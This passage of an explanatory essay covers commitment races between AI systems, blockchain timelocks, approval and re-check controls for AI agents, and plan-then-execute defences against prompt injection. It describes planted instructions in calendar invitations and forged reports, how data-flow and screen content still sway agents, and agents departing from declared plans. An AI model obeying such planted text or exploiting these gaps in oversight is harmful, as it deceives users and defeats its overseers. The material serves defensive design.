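Caruana and Einav solve the game backwards from the deadline. An entrant in a fight would save 10 by leaving, so it will leave at any point before time 10. The incumbent can therefore drive the entrant out by starting a fight. Doing so raises the incumbent's payoff from 5 to 10, which is worth the cost until time 5. After time 5 the entrant could enter without provoking a fight, but entry then costs more than 5 and brings in only 3. So the entrant stays out from the start, the incumbent never fights, and the incumbent gets 12 and the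 entrant 0.

If each firm instead made one binding choice, the result would depend on who chose first. If the entrant did, it would enter, leaving the incumbent with 5 and the entrant with 3. If the incumbent did, it would fight, and would get 10 while the entrant got 0. With the rising cost, the incumbent gets 12 because it can still start a fight during the period when entry would otherwise be profitable. A rule that bound it to peace at the outset would reduce its payoff to 5.

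Players can also postpone a change on purpose. In another example, one player announces an action it does not want and holds it until the other player would lose by changing its own. The first player then switches at a cost of 7 and ends up with 6, whereas it would have ended up with 1 if it had switched at the start. A pending action may therefore have already had its intended effect on the other player by the time its owner cancels it.

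Caruana and Einav prove that when two players can both revise often enough, the exact order and timing of their moves almost never affect the result, so neither gains an advantage by acting a moment sooner. The proof doesn't generally extend to games with three or more players, where who moves next can matter.

### Hurrying to be bound first

Committing first does help when a single binding choice decides the outcome. In the production game, the company earns 4.80 instead of 3.20 if it binds itself first. If the rival binds itself to moderate output first, the rival earns 4.80 instead of the 2.40 it would have earned by moving second. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents which judge actions purely by their consequences can be drawn into a race to commit first. They give way to commitments they have learned about, so each wants to make its own before learning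 about anyone else's. For example, two drivers heading for each other may both throw out their steering wheels to force the other to swerve, leaving neither able to do so.

Kokotajlo worries about advanced AI systems that can change their own code. Two such systems might each resolve to punish anyone who exploits them, but discover only when they meet that they disagree about what a fair division is. When he first published these claims, he described them as weakly held, and the argument is still mostly conceptual.

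A small example shows what a delay could change. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and each can claim 8 or make a modest claim. If both make modest claims, each gets 5. If only one claims 8, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both claim 8, neither gets anything. If both bind themselves without seeing the other's choice, each claims 8 with probability 0.6 in the symmetric equilibrium. There is then a 36 percent chance that both get nothing, and each agent's expected payoff is 3.2.

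Suppose a rule now makes every claim visible and cancellable for two days. If one agent loses the right to cancel on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday, they no longer clash. The agent with the later deadline sees that the other's claim of 8 is fixed, so it takes 2 rather than nothing. The other agent gets the 8, so whoever sets the deadlines decides who wins. If both agents lose the right to cancel at the same instant, they face the original game just before the deadline, and the 36 percent risk returns. Letting agents cancel only at random times may also favour one side. Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2013) found that, in two-by-two games where the players prefer different equilibria, the payoffs and how often each player can revise determine which equilibrium results.

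A cancellable delay seems most useful when agents clash out of ignorance. Kokotajlo's two systems might each withdraw or reword their threats if they discovered the mismatch while the commitments were still pending. The delay is less useful against an agent that knows the risk and hopes the other will back down.

Such an agent can also give up its right to cancel. It might file its claim and then stop running, which, like throwing out the steering wheel, would leave nobody able to change course. To prevent this, the rule would have to let a manager or some other party cancel the claim, and that party would have to be willing to do so under pressure.

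The delay may also begin too late. In Kokotajlo's argument, "first" refers to what agents have learned about each other, and clock time is only a metaphor for it. If one agent can predict that another will never back down, it may give way before either has filed anything. A waiting period for orders doesn't affect a policy already written into an agent's code. It also doesn't bind agents the rule doesn't cover, and an agent that has to wait may find that one of them has already claimed 8.

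Finally, a mandatory right to cancel would weaken useful commitments along with harmful ones. The supplier that needs a firm order on Monday would have to wait until Wednesday to start production.

A rising cancellation charge might work better than a free right to cancel. Suppose backing down from a clash is worth 2 to one agent and 2.5 to the other. While the charge is between 2 and 2.5, only the second agent would back down. By Caruana and Einav's reasoning, the second agent foresees this and makes the modest claim from the start, so there is no clash and no reward for speed. This favors the agent with less to gain from backing down, which is unfair. If both agents have exactly the same amount to gain, the order of moves matters again.

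Agents could also try to remove the advantage of committing early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Kokotajlo, proposed refusing an unfair demand just often enough that the claimant gains nothing by making it. For example, an agent would accept a demand for 8 slightly less than five times in eight, so the claimant would expect less than the 5 it could have had from a modest demand. Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably handle such cases well but was not confident that the systems people build will do so. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that agents avoid simulating each other until they have committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now suggests only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating.

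When someone does claim 8, Yudkowsky's policy gives the agent an expected payoff of 2 × 5/8 = 1.25, although it could get 2 by accepting. If the agent is free to reconsider at that point and cares only about the payoff from that offer, it will accept, and the policy will not deter a claimant that expects this.

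## Timelocks and queues: how a decided action is held until it runs

An agent may decide to refuse unfair demands and still accept one when it arrives, because it is free to reconsider. A company that wants its agent to keep to a decision has to store that decision where the agent can't revoke it.

A timelock is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that can hold money and run code, that blocks a scheduled operation until a set time has passed. Developers usually install one to protect users from the people who control a program, since the wait gives users time to leave before a change they dislike takes effect. Whether it also restrains the people who scheduled the change depends on who may schedule, cancel and run operations.

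### From scheduled to done

The company OpenZeppelin publishes standard components for blockchain programs. In its *Timelock Controller*, an operation is always unset, waiting, ready or done. Suppose the company in the purchase example used this component with a minimum delay of two days. On Monday the agent, which has the proposer role, schedules the order, which changes from unset to waiting. On Wednesday the delay ends and the order becomes ready. Someone with the executor role can then run it, after which it is done. Until it runs, anyone with the canceller role can return it to unset.

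OpenZeppelin's version for the Sui blockchain adds a fifth state, expired. The example in OpenZeppelin's *Timelock* has a minimum delay of 24 hours and a grace period of seven days. An operation scheduled at noon on Monday could therefore run from noon on Tuesday until noon on the following Tuesday. After that, it can only be cancelled. IPOR, a blockchain finance project, gives five days as its standard grace period. According to OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference*, operations never expire in the company's version for Solidity, the main programming language of the Ethereum blockchain, so an executor could run one long after the reasons for it had gone.

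Scheduling also fixes the content of an operation. According to Hyperlane, which connects blockchains and uses the same component, an executor can run only the exact call that the proposer scheduled. To change a pending operation, someone has to cancel it and schedule a new one, which restarts the timer. An agent that decided on Tuesday to halve Monday's order would have to wait until Thursday for the smaller order to run. The US rule on insiders' trading plans has a similar effect, because a changed plan counts as a new one.

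OpenZeppelin's timelock component makes its initial proposers cancellers as well. If a company sets it up with an agent as a proposer and leaves the other settings alone, the agent can cancel its queued actions before they run. To bind the agent to its decisions, the company would have to remove its canceller role.

Even that may not be enough, because a timelock sets only the earliest time an operation can run and doesn't make anyone run it. If the agent is the only executor, it can decline to run the order after a bad report, and the order is worth 30, just as if the agent could cancel. OpenZeppelin also allows an open executor role, which lets anyone run an operation once it is ready. The agent would then run the order if the goods were good, and the supplier would run it if they were bad, because the supplier would receive 100 for goods worth 40. The order would run in either case and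 be worth 6.

The timelock should also hold the money for the order. OpenZeppelin recommends this because the timelock, not the user, carries out the transaction. If the agent kept control of the money, it could spend it elsewhere before Wednesday, leaving nothing to pay for the goods.

### Why the delay has to apply to itself

If the agent could change the minimum delay immediately, it could set the delay to zero and place an order that ran at once. OpenZeppelin's component therefore requires a change to the minimum delay to wait in the queue like any other operation.

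With a two-day delay, an agent's request on Monday to abolish the delay takes effect on Wednesday. The agent can then place an order that runs immediately, but that order runs no sooner than if the agent had placed it on Monday. Only its later orders run sooner than they would have under the delay. The company has two days to notice the request and cancel it, so the protection lasts only if somebody is watching the queue.

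In the Sui version, a change to the delay affects only operations scheduled after the change takes effect. The agent therefore can't speed up a pending order by shortening the delay, and a company that needs more time to study the order has to cancel it, because lengthening the delay won't postpone it.

The power to assign roles needs similar protection, since an agent that could make itself a canceller would no longer be bound by its queued decisions. OpenZeppelin advises any outside administrator who helped set up the timelock to give up that role promptly. A draft standard for Ethereum, *ERC-XXXX Time-Delayed Access Control*, delays granting and removing roles too. While a removal is pending, a hijacked agent keeps its powers. The draft allows different delays for granting and removing a role, so a company could make removal much faster.

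Cancellers need a limit as well. In *GovernorTimelock*, used by the blockchain lending business Maple Finance, the canceller can cancel proposals but not role changes. Without this limit, a canceller could block every attempt to replace it.

These rules don't help if the protected program accepts instructions from some other timelock. OpenZeppelin warns that developers using the basic functions of the Sui version must check which timelock an instruction came from, and that forgetting to do so silently disables the delay. It recommends a second set of functions that makes the check automatically. Without the check, an instruction from another timelock can substitute for the delayed action, much as the second supplier does in the purchase example.

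### Fixing a decision without revealing it

A timelock usually shows everyone what is pending, and a company may not want competitors to read its orders. A hash commitment fixes a decision without revealing it. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find a second text that gives the same string. On Monday the agent publishes the hash of its order combined with a salt, a long random number that stops competitors from finding the order by hashing every likely one. On Wednesday it reveals the order and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the order is Monday's. But publishing a hash doesn't move any money, and the agent can stay silent on Wednesday. It could also publish separate hashes of "buy" and "don't buy" and reveal whichever suits Tuesday's report. To force execution, the company would need a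 program that already holds the payment and the instructions, or a deposit that the agent forfeits if it doesn't reveal and carry out its decision.

OpenZeppelin also identifies each operation by a hash of its content and a salt, but the content is public, so the salt only distinguishes operations that would otherwise be identical. Secrecy would also defeat some purposes of commitment. In the production game, the rival reduced its output because it could see that the company had fixed a high one. If the company had published only a hash of its order, the rival could not have seen this until the company revealed the order.

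### Compound's repair had to wait too

Compound is a blockchain program for lending and borrowing. People who hold its token, COMP, vote on changes to it. According to Compound's newsletter, Proposal 62 took effect on 29 September 2021, after a vote of 729,781 to 0. The proposal set separate COMP reward rates for lenders and borrowers and fixed an earlier bug, but it introduced another that let some users claim far too many tokens.

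Within hours, users had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Robert Leshner, founder of the company that first developed Compound, estimated that the loss could reach 280,000 COMP. He also said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change required a seven-day process.

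That process consisted of a review, a vote and a timelock. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that one of its aims was to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. It also delayed the repair. ForkLog quotes a 7 October announcement that the repair, Proposal 64, had passed by 1,037,107 votes to 0 and could take effect in two days. The earliest date for the repair was therefore 9 October, ten days after the faulty update.

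The losses kept growing in the meantime. By 3 October, Leshner was reporting that 354,000 COMP had gone, according to CoinMarketCap, and he put the total at risk at 490,000 COMP, or about $150 million. If someone had been able to stop the payments on the first evening, Compound would have kept the roughly 186,000 COMP that users claimed between then and 3 October, worth about $55 million at the first evening's price. Published dollar totals differ, partly because the price of COMP moved, so the token counts are a better guide.

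The wait before Proposal 62 took effect had not helped either. People had time to examine the code, but nobody voted against the proposal, and the fault became obvious only when the code ran. In the purchase example, this is like a test report that comes out on Thursday, after the order has been executed. By then only an offsetting action was possible, and it had to go through the same slow process.

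Another proposal would have temporarily stopped the rewards. A participant called Arr00 cancelled it after the vote because it would have made transactions fail and broken other programs that relied on claiming COMP. The delay gave participants time to drop an action they had found harmful, but they couldn't speed up one they urgently needed.

Compound might have avoided much of the loss if someone had held a right to pause payments immediately, with no power to make any other change. But even a pause can do damage, as the cancelled proposal shows. Hyperlane recommends timelocks particularly for actions that are important but rarely urgent, whereas a repair made while money is draining away is both important and urgent.

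### Stored calls and second checks

Many AI agents already have to wait for approval before they act. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent products relied on some form of approval while running. An action held for approval waits for an answer, not for a minimum time, so approval is not an enforced delay in the sense used here. The order can run within seconds if the manager approves it that quickly. To give news time to arrive, the company would have to combine approval with a fixed hold.

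Approval can also take hours or days, so the designer has to decide what should run once it is given. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system for managing work orders in which agents can use 85 tools, 20 of which require approval. When a call needs approval, the system saves a snapshot of it, including the tool's name, the parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. If the approver agrees, the system restores the snapshot and continues from that point, with "no parameter drift". If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reasons.

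The agent can do other work in the meantime, such as reading Tuesday's report or looking for another supplier, but the order it submitted on Monday stays the same. Pan and Hou describe only two outcomes for a waiting call, approval and rejection, so news can affect what happens to the order only through the approver. If the manager approves the order on Wednesday without seeing the report, it is worth 6.

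Pan and Hou compared their system with a conventional one on 50 tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 64 to 88 percent. But the two systems differed in many ways, so this result doesn't show how well the stored snapshots worked.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes checking the action again after approval. Faramesh evaluates every action using the action itself in a standard form, the company's current policies and the current state of the system. It then permits, denies or defers the action. When a person approves a deferred action, Faramesh adds the approval to the system's state and repeats the evaluation. It can still deny the approved action if the policies have become stricter since Monday or some other relevant fact has changed.

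A permit can also have an expiry time, after which Faramesh must evaluate the action again. An operator can revoke a permit before the action runs, and if the evaluation fails for technical reasons, the action doesn't run.

Suppose the company's policy denies any order for goods that have received a bad report. If the manager approves the order on Monday and Faramesh evaluates it again on Wednesday, only good orders run, so the order is worth 30. If the policy covers only the price and the supplier, the second evaluation won't stop a bad order, and the order is worth 6. Re-evaluation in effect adds conditions to the agent's order, but the company writes them. As usual with conditional plans, they cover only the events that their author thought of.

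A second check can make up for some of the manager's mistakes. Suppose the manager catches a share *r* of the bad orders and the policy catches a share *s* of those the manager misses, while neither stops a good order. The order is then worth

6 + 24[*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*].

If both shares are one half, this comes to 24, compared with 18 for the manager alone.

Faramesh evaluates the stored action without asking the agent to reconsider. The agent could still influence the result if it could edit the records that the policy depends on. For example, it could cancel its own order by marking the supplier as unapproved. To bind the agent, the company must prevent it from writing to those records as well as to the queue.

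Fatmi tested Faramesh on a single computer. A typical decision took about 2 milliseconds, and a million repeated requests for the same action never caused it to run twice. These tests measured speed and consistency, not how often a second evaluation would stop a bad action.

A company can combine the two approaches. Pan and Hou's snapshot ensures the action that runs is the one the approver saw, and Fatmi's second evaluation accounts for what has changed in the meantime. Faramesh also identifies the action by a hash, so a changed action would need a new decision.

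### An approval for one result

Under European payment rules, as Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code that a payer uses to approve a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. This requirement sets no minimum wait and doesn't cover the goods being bought. Kodathala and colleagues also found in a 2026 audit that many of the software systems that run AI agents did not tie approval to the exact action.

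An action can run exactly as approved and still have a result that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change, but an automatic rule also inserts a notification. The agent sent the right command and the database reported success, but the company had not approved the notification.

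In the EffectMatch system, each approval lists the changes that the company accepts. It is valid only while the relevant facts are the same as when the company gave it. If the company approves a payment and then blocks the vendor, for example, the approval lapses. Each approval also covers only one attempt, so if the software crashes after starting to use it, the agent needs a new one before trying again.

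With a suitable database, EffectMatch first makes the change provisionally. It lists everything that would change and compares this list with the approved one. If they match, it makes the change permanent. If its list includes an extra notification, it reverses the whole change, including the invoice update. It also stops if it cannot establish that its list is complete.

A payment through an outside service is harder to protect because EffectMatch can't always try it out first. It can restrict the request, check the result afterwards and block later steps that depend on it, but it can't take the money back. The useful checks have to come before execution, as with the confidential email that no later message could undo.

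Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on public test tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. For 12 of these, they worked out the correct result in advance from the request, the initial data and the business rules. They ran each task normally and then with deliberate faults, such as a missing or altered change. EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. A simpler system that reversed changes only when a tool reported an error accepted all 117 wrong runs, because none of the faults triggered an error.

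Another test covered 206 tasks with missing or repeated changes. Again EffectMatch accepted all 618 correct runs and no wrong results. But here the approved result came from an earlier correct run of the same task. The test shows that EffectMatch can compare two results reliably, but not that a company could write down the correct result in advance for so many different tasks, which may be harder.

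Further tests supported tying each approval to a starting state and a single use. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check that an approval belonged to the current attempt and its starting state, the system accepted all 45 runs that used an approval meant for another attempt. Those runs produced correct results, so comparing results alone would not have revealed the problem. Removing the one-use rule produced a duplicate action in all 20 trials.

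In 54 runs of EffectMatch with live agents, across three set-ups, 51 saved the correct result at first, and the other three did so after the researchers corrected how the software finished a task. The extra checks typically added about 1 millisecond in local tests. In all these experiments the researchers chose the faults and knew which records to monitor, so the perfect scores don't show how well EffectMatch would handle a side effect that nobody had thought to monitor.

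Tying an approval to a prior state changes what happens to the order if the manager does nothing. Suppose the manager approves the order on Monday, and the approval records that there is no report yet. When the report arrives on Tuesday, the approval lapses whether the goods are good or bad. If the manager then reads the report and approves the order again only when the goods are good, the order is worth 30. If the manager doesn't respond, the order never runs and is worth 0, compared with 6 for an unconditional order. If the recorded facts don't cover the report, the approval stays valid and the order is again worth 6. The company therefore has to choose which facts should reopen a decision when they change.

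### Who should be able to cancel

The existing systems differ in who can cancel an action. In OpenZeppelin, proposers can by default, while in IPOR, role administrators and separately appointed guardians can. In Pan and Hou's system, an approver can reject a waiting call. In Fatmi's, an operator can revoke a permit.

The table compares the possibilities for the purchase example. It assumes that the manager learns about the goods independently of the agent, cancels half of the bad orders and never cancels a good one. The columns show the expected value of an order for three kinds of agent: one that judges every report correctly, one that has been misled into cancelling everything, and one that never cancels.

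| Who may cancel | Agent cancels only bad orders | Agent cancels every order | Agent never cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| The manager | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Either of them | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Both, but only if they agree | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| Neither | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent is reliable, giving it the right to cancel is best. If only the manager may cancel, the order is worth 18 whatever the agent does. The agent cannot change the order later, but the manager can still correct half of the mistakes. An order that nobody can cancel restrains the agent equally well but is worth only 6.

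If either the manager or the agent can cancel an order, the manager can cancel bad orders that the agent doesn't, but the agent can also cancel good ones. Requiring both to agree prevents those cancellations, but it also lets the agent block the manager from cancelling a bad order.

Even if only the manager has the right to withdraw an order, the supplier doesn't have a firm order, because the company can still withdraw it through the manager. If the supplier's trust matters more than correcting mistakes, the company may have to give up the manager's right to withdraw too.

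If the manager simply cancels whatever the agent recommends, the second row of the table becomes identical to the first. To avoid this, the manager could get the test report directly from the laboratory and check the order in the payment system's records instead of relying on the agent's description.

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the description matters, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30 percent of the attacks when they read the agent's own account of the action, and 98 percent when separate software produced the description from the actual call. They also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. These figures may not apply to human approvers, but a manager who reads only the agent's account faces the same difficulty.

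The manager also needs enough time. Suppose a careful review takes 10 minutes, so one person can do 48 in an eight-hour day, and the agent places 200 orders a day. Even a manager who spots every bad order among those reviewed will catch only 24 percent of all bad orders. The average order is then worth 6 + 24 × 0.24 = 11.76. The company could review the largest orders first or limit how many the agent may place. Lengthening the delay would not help for long, because the backlog would grow by 152 orders every day.

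The hold must also overlap with the manager's working hours after the news arrives. If the report comes out at six on Tuesday evening and the order runs at eight on Wednesday morning, a manager who starts work at nine cannot cancel it in time, even with a two-day wait. Moving execution to noon would give the manager three hours to cancel.

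## Fixing an AI agent's plan before it reads new data

So far, the purchasing agent has had to order without the report because the report came out a day later. A company can get the same effect without a delay by making the agent decide what to do before it opens a report that is already available. The whole task may take only three seconds, but the report can't affect a choice the agent has already had to make. Designers use this form of precommitment, which relies on the order of events, mainly against prompt injection.

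### Deciding first, reading second

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this arrangement plan-then-execute. The agent receives the user's request and writes a list of tool calls. The harness freezes the list before the agent reads web pages, messages or other outside data. If that data contains a planted instruction to use some other tool, the call doesn't run because it isn't on the list.

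Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable protection. They prefer more limited agents, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action.

Whether the agent commits before or after reading matters more here than how long any hold lasts. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a forged report and then places an order, which the payment system holds for two days without letting anyone cancel it. The forger has already influenced the order, and the binding delay only stops others from correcting it. If the agent had settled the order before opening the report, the forgery could not have affected it, even if the payment system had held the order for only a second.

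For the same reason, plan-then-execute does not protect against an instruction hidden in the user's own request, which the agent reads before it plans. A user might paste in text from a website without noticing that it contains such an instruction.

### What a planted instruction can still change

In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans one call to read today's calendar and another to send an email to John Doe's address, leaving the body blank until the calendar is available.

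Suppose a stranger sends the user an invitation and uses its description to tell the assistant to delete the inbox and forward the schedule to an outside address. An agent that chose each call after seeing the last result might follow these instructions. The frozen plan contains no call that deletes anything and already sets John Doe's address as the recipient, so neither instruction can work.

But a model has to write the body of the email from the calendar, and in doing so it reads the invitation. The stranger can therefore make the email leave out a meeting, give the wrong time for another or announce that the user has resigned. Software designers distinguish control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order, from data flow, meaning the values that pass between them. The frozen plan fixes the control flow but not the parts of the data flow that it leaves blank.

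Leaving the quantity blank in a purchase plan could be expensive. If the plan is to read a report and then choose the quantity based on it, a forged report can't make the agent buy from another supplier, but it might make the agent order 1,000 units instead of 10.

One remedy is to restrict what can go into the blank. In an example from *L3M* (2026), an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write, but it never reads them. A second model, which has no access to the project's files or the network, reads each report and answers a single question about it. The software accepts only one of three words as the answer and passes that word to the agent, so an attacker who takes over the second model can only choose among those words. Each report can then convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to the agent, provided the timing and failures of the call to the second model reveal nothing more.

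The purchasing agent could use the same method, with "good" and "bad" as the permitted answers and the quantity fixed in advance. As with a conditional order, a forged report could then only trigger a bad purchase or prevent a good one. The method doesn't work for the email, because nobody can reduce a day's schedule to one word from a short list.

### Controlling where the data goes

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts the data flow as well. A language model that receives only the user's request writes a short program for the task, and an interpreter runs it. When the program has to extract something from untrusted text, it calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The first model never receives the result, so text hidden in it can't influence that model. For example, the first model can write an instruction to send an email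 to whatever address the quarantined model finds, without ever receiving the address.

CaMeL also tags every value with its source. Anything the program computes from untrusted data counts as untrusted too. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags on its inputs against a policy for that tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes such agents mathematically, gives the example of an email tool that sends a message only if the subject and body are trusted, so planted text can't affect either. But the policy doesn't require a trusted recipient, so a genuine message could still go to the wrong person if the address is forged.

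The same policy would block the email if applied to John Doe's schedule. The email's body comes from a calendar that strangers can write to, so the interpreter would block an accurate summary as well as a false one. The company would have to relax the policy for this task or ask the user to approve the message.

Refusals like this reduce the number of tasks an agent can finish. Researchers usually measure the effect on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 user tasks and planted attacks. According to *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30 percent) without an attack and 31 percent of the attacked runs. The SecureClaw system, which lets the agent keep choosing calls as it reads, completed 59 of the 97 tasks and 57 percent of the attacked runs.

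SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to compare it with their own system, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks while still completing many AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL's security result therefore looks dependable, but the 30 percent figure may understate its task success.

Results from another system, *SPA* (2026), separate the effect of planning first from the effect of controlling the data. With a plan written in advance but no control over the data, SPA completed 53.0 percent of AgentDojo tasks, and 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded. With data control added, it completed 29.0 percent of tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Fixing the plan first therefore provided almost all the measured security, while adding data control stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced task completion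 by 24 percentage points. Data control may be more useful than these results suggest, because a test in which most attacks attempt an extra payment or deletion will record few falsified summaries.

### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

The main objection to a frozen plan is that an agent can't plan many tasks before it has read new data. Li and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo benchmark hides this problem. They found that only 6 of its 97 tasks required the agent to plan again partway through. An agent asked to pay a particular bill, for example, can predict from the start that it will read the file and then send the money.

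Li and colleagues therefore built AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require new planning. Each task also contains a helpful instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout notice to log in first. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53 percent of the tasks, and 38 percent of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent completed none of the tasks, whether it used GPT-4o or any of the three other models in the main comparison. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but this does not show that it can protect an agent while leaving it able to complete these tasks.

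A less rigid system called DRIFT also starts from a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30 percent of the AgentDyn tasks, and 0.83 percent of attacks succeeded. It prevented nearly all the attacks that worked on the unprotected agent, but completed a little over half as many tasks as that agent did.

CaMeL's score of zero doesn't predict how it would do on an ordinary mixture of tasks, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require replanning. They also tested mainly older models, because newer ones had probably learned in training to resist the standard attack. If so, a frozen plan adds less protection to an agent built on a newer model, at least against attacks the model already recognises.

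The usual way to let a fixed plan respond to new data is to write branches into it. In an example from *TraceGrant* (2026), a user wants a meeting at 10:00, or at 16:00 if the earlier time is taken. The calendar shows that 10:00 is taken and contains a planted instruction to send data out and delete email. The agent books 16:00, and the planted instruction has no effect because the authorised plan includes no email action. A stranger who could add a false appointment at 10:00 could still move the meeting, but only to 16:00, which the user had already accepted.

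Listing the possibilities in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because windows may already be open and buttons may not be where the agent expects them. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting and called the result CaMeL-NOVA. A planning model writes the complete program, with all its branches, before any model has seen the screen. While the program runs, one model describes the screen and another answers yes or no to a question the planner wrote, such as whether the login page is open. The interpreter then takes the corresponding branch.

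These plans are long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan is fallback steps that go unused in any given run.

The branches improve performance. On one set of 60 tasks, CaMeL without the new planning method solved 4 at the first attempt, and CaMeL-NOVA solved 25. But much of the performance is still lost. On 109 tasks matched to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 at the first attempt and 62 when Foerster and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. Their statement that the method keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance is based on the second result. That result assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded and that the failures did no harm, but a purchasing agent that made five attempts might place five orders.

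Foerster and colleagues also tested a variant of the Fides system, which calls the planner again after every step but hides what the tools returned. It solved 20 of the 60 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 25 for CaMeL-NOVA. It used about 30 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL-NOVA used about twice as many. A planner gains little from being able to revise its plan if it can't see any new information.

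Branches also let untrusted data influence control flow, because content on the screen can mislead the model that reads it and so determine which branch the program takes. The extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this. An attacker still can't add a step that the planner didn't write, but this guarantee is weaker when the agent clicks on a screen than when it calls a calendar tool. The effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, while a call that books a meeting can only book a meeting.

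*ActionEngine* (2026) takes another approach, which doesn't require the planner to foresee every case. The planner writes one program in advance, and if a step fails, a repair component observes the situation, reasons and acts until the problem is solved. It may edit the faulty step or change the whole plan. This handles surprises better, but the plan stays fixed only as long as the program works. Anyone who can make a step fail can open the plan to changes by a component that reads the new data.

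Whether to freeze the plan comes down to how often each kind of trouble occurs. In the purchase example, suppose the agent's plan is to read the report and order only if the goods are good. With probability *u*, something comes up that the plan doesn't cover, such as a request to register on the supplier's website, and the agent buys nothing. If surprises are as common among good goods as bad, the frozen plan is worth

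30(1 − *u*).

An agent that plans as it reads would deal with the surprise, so its expected value would still be 30 before any losses from planted instructions. Suppose each successful planted instruction costs the company 100. If *u* is 0.1, the frozen plan is worth 27, so it is better only if planted instructions succeed in more than 3 percent of purchases. At the 38 percent success rate that Li and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, about 8 percent of reports would have to contain one. An agent that resisted 99 out of 100 planted instructions would do better without the frozen plan even if every report contained one.

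### Do agents keep a plan that nothing enforces?

Instead of using the lock, a company might have its agent write a plan and trust it to follow that plan, as McClennen's resolute agent would. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents follow their own plans. They asked three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, to write a plan for each task. They then gave each plan back as text to the model that wrote it and let the model act one step at a time.

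The tasks came from four benchmarks that cover simulated household chores (ALFWorld), work on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). Oota and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds. A rule-based program matched the actions to the plan. It counted a plan as kept only if every step it could score appeared in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The table gives the percentage of plans kept, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

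| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

Outside WebArena, every model broke more than half of its plans. Gemma kept the smallest share, 12.1 percent, on software repairs, a result that the paper's abstract omits from its range of 22 to 45 percent. Models generally broke longer plans more often, although some groups of long plans were small.

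Some decline with length is unavoidable. If an agent were equally likely to depart from its plan at every step, doubling the plan's length would square the share of plans it kept. DeepSeek-V4 comes close to this on WebArena, where it kept 69 percent of plans with 4 or 5 steps and 45 percent of those with 8 to 10, compared with the roughly 48 percent that squaring would give. The drop is much steeper on ALFWorld, where Qwen3.6 kept 36.5 percent of the shorter plans but only 1 percent of the longer ones, compared with about 13 percent from squaring.

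Part of that steep drop for unenforced plans may come from agents running out of steps rather than abandoning their plans. Each run had a limited number of steps, and a plan that the agent didn't finish counted as broken. Even when software forced the agent to follow a fixed plan on ALFWorld, the agent finished the plan in only 54 to 73 percent of tasks.

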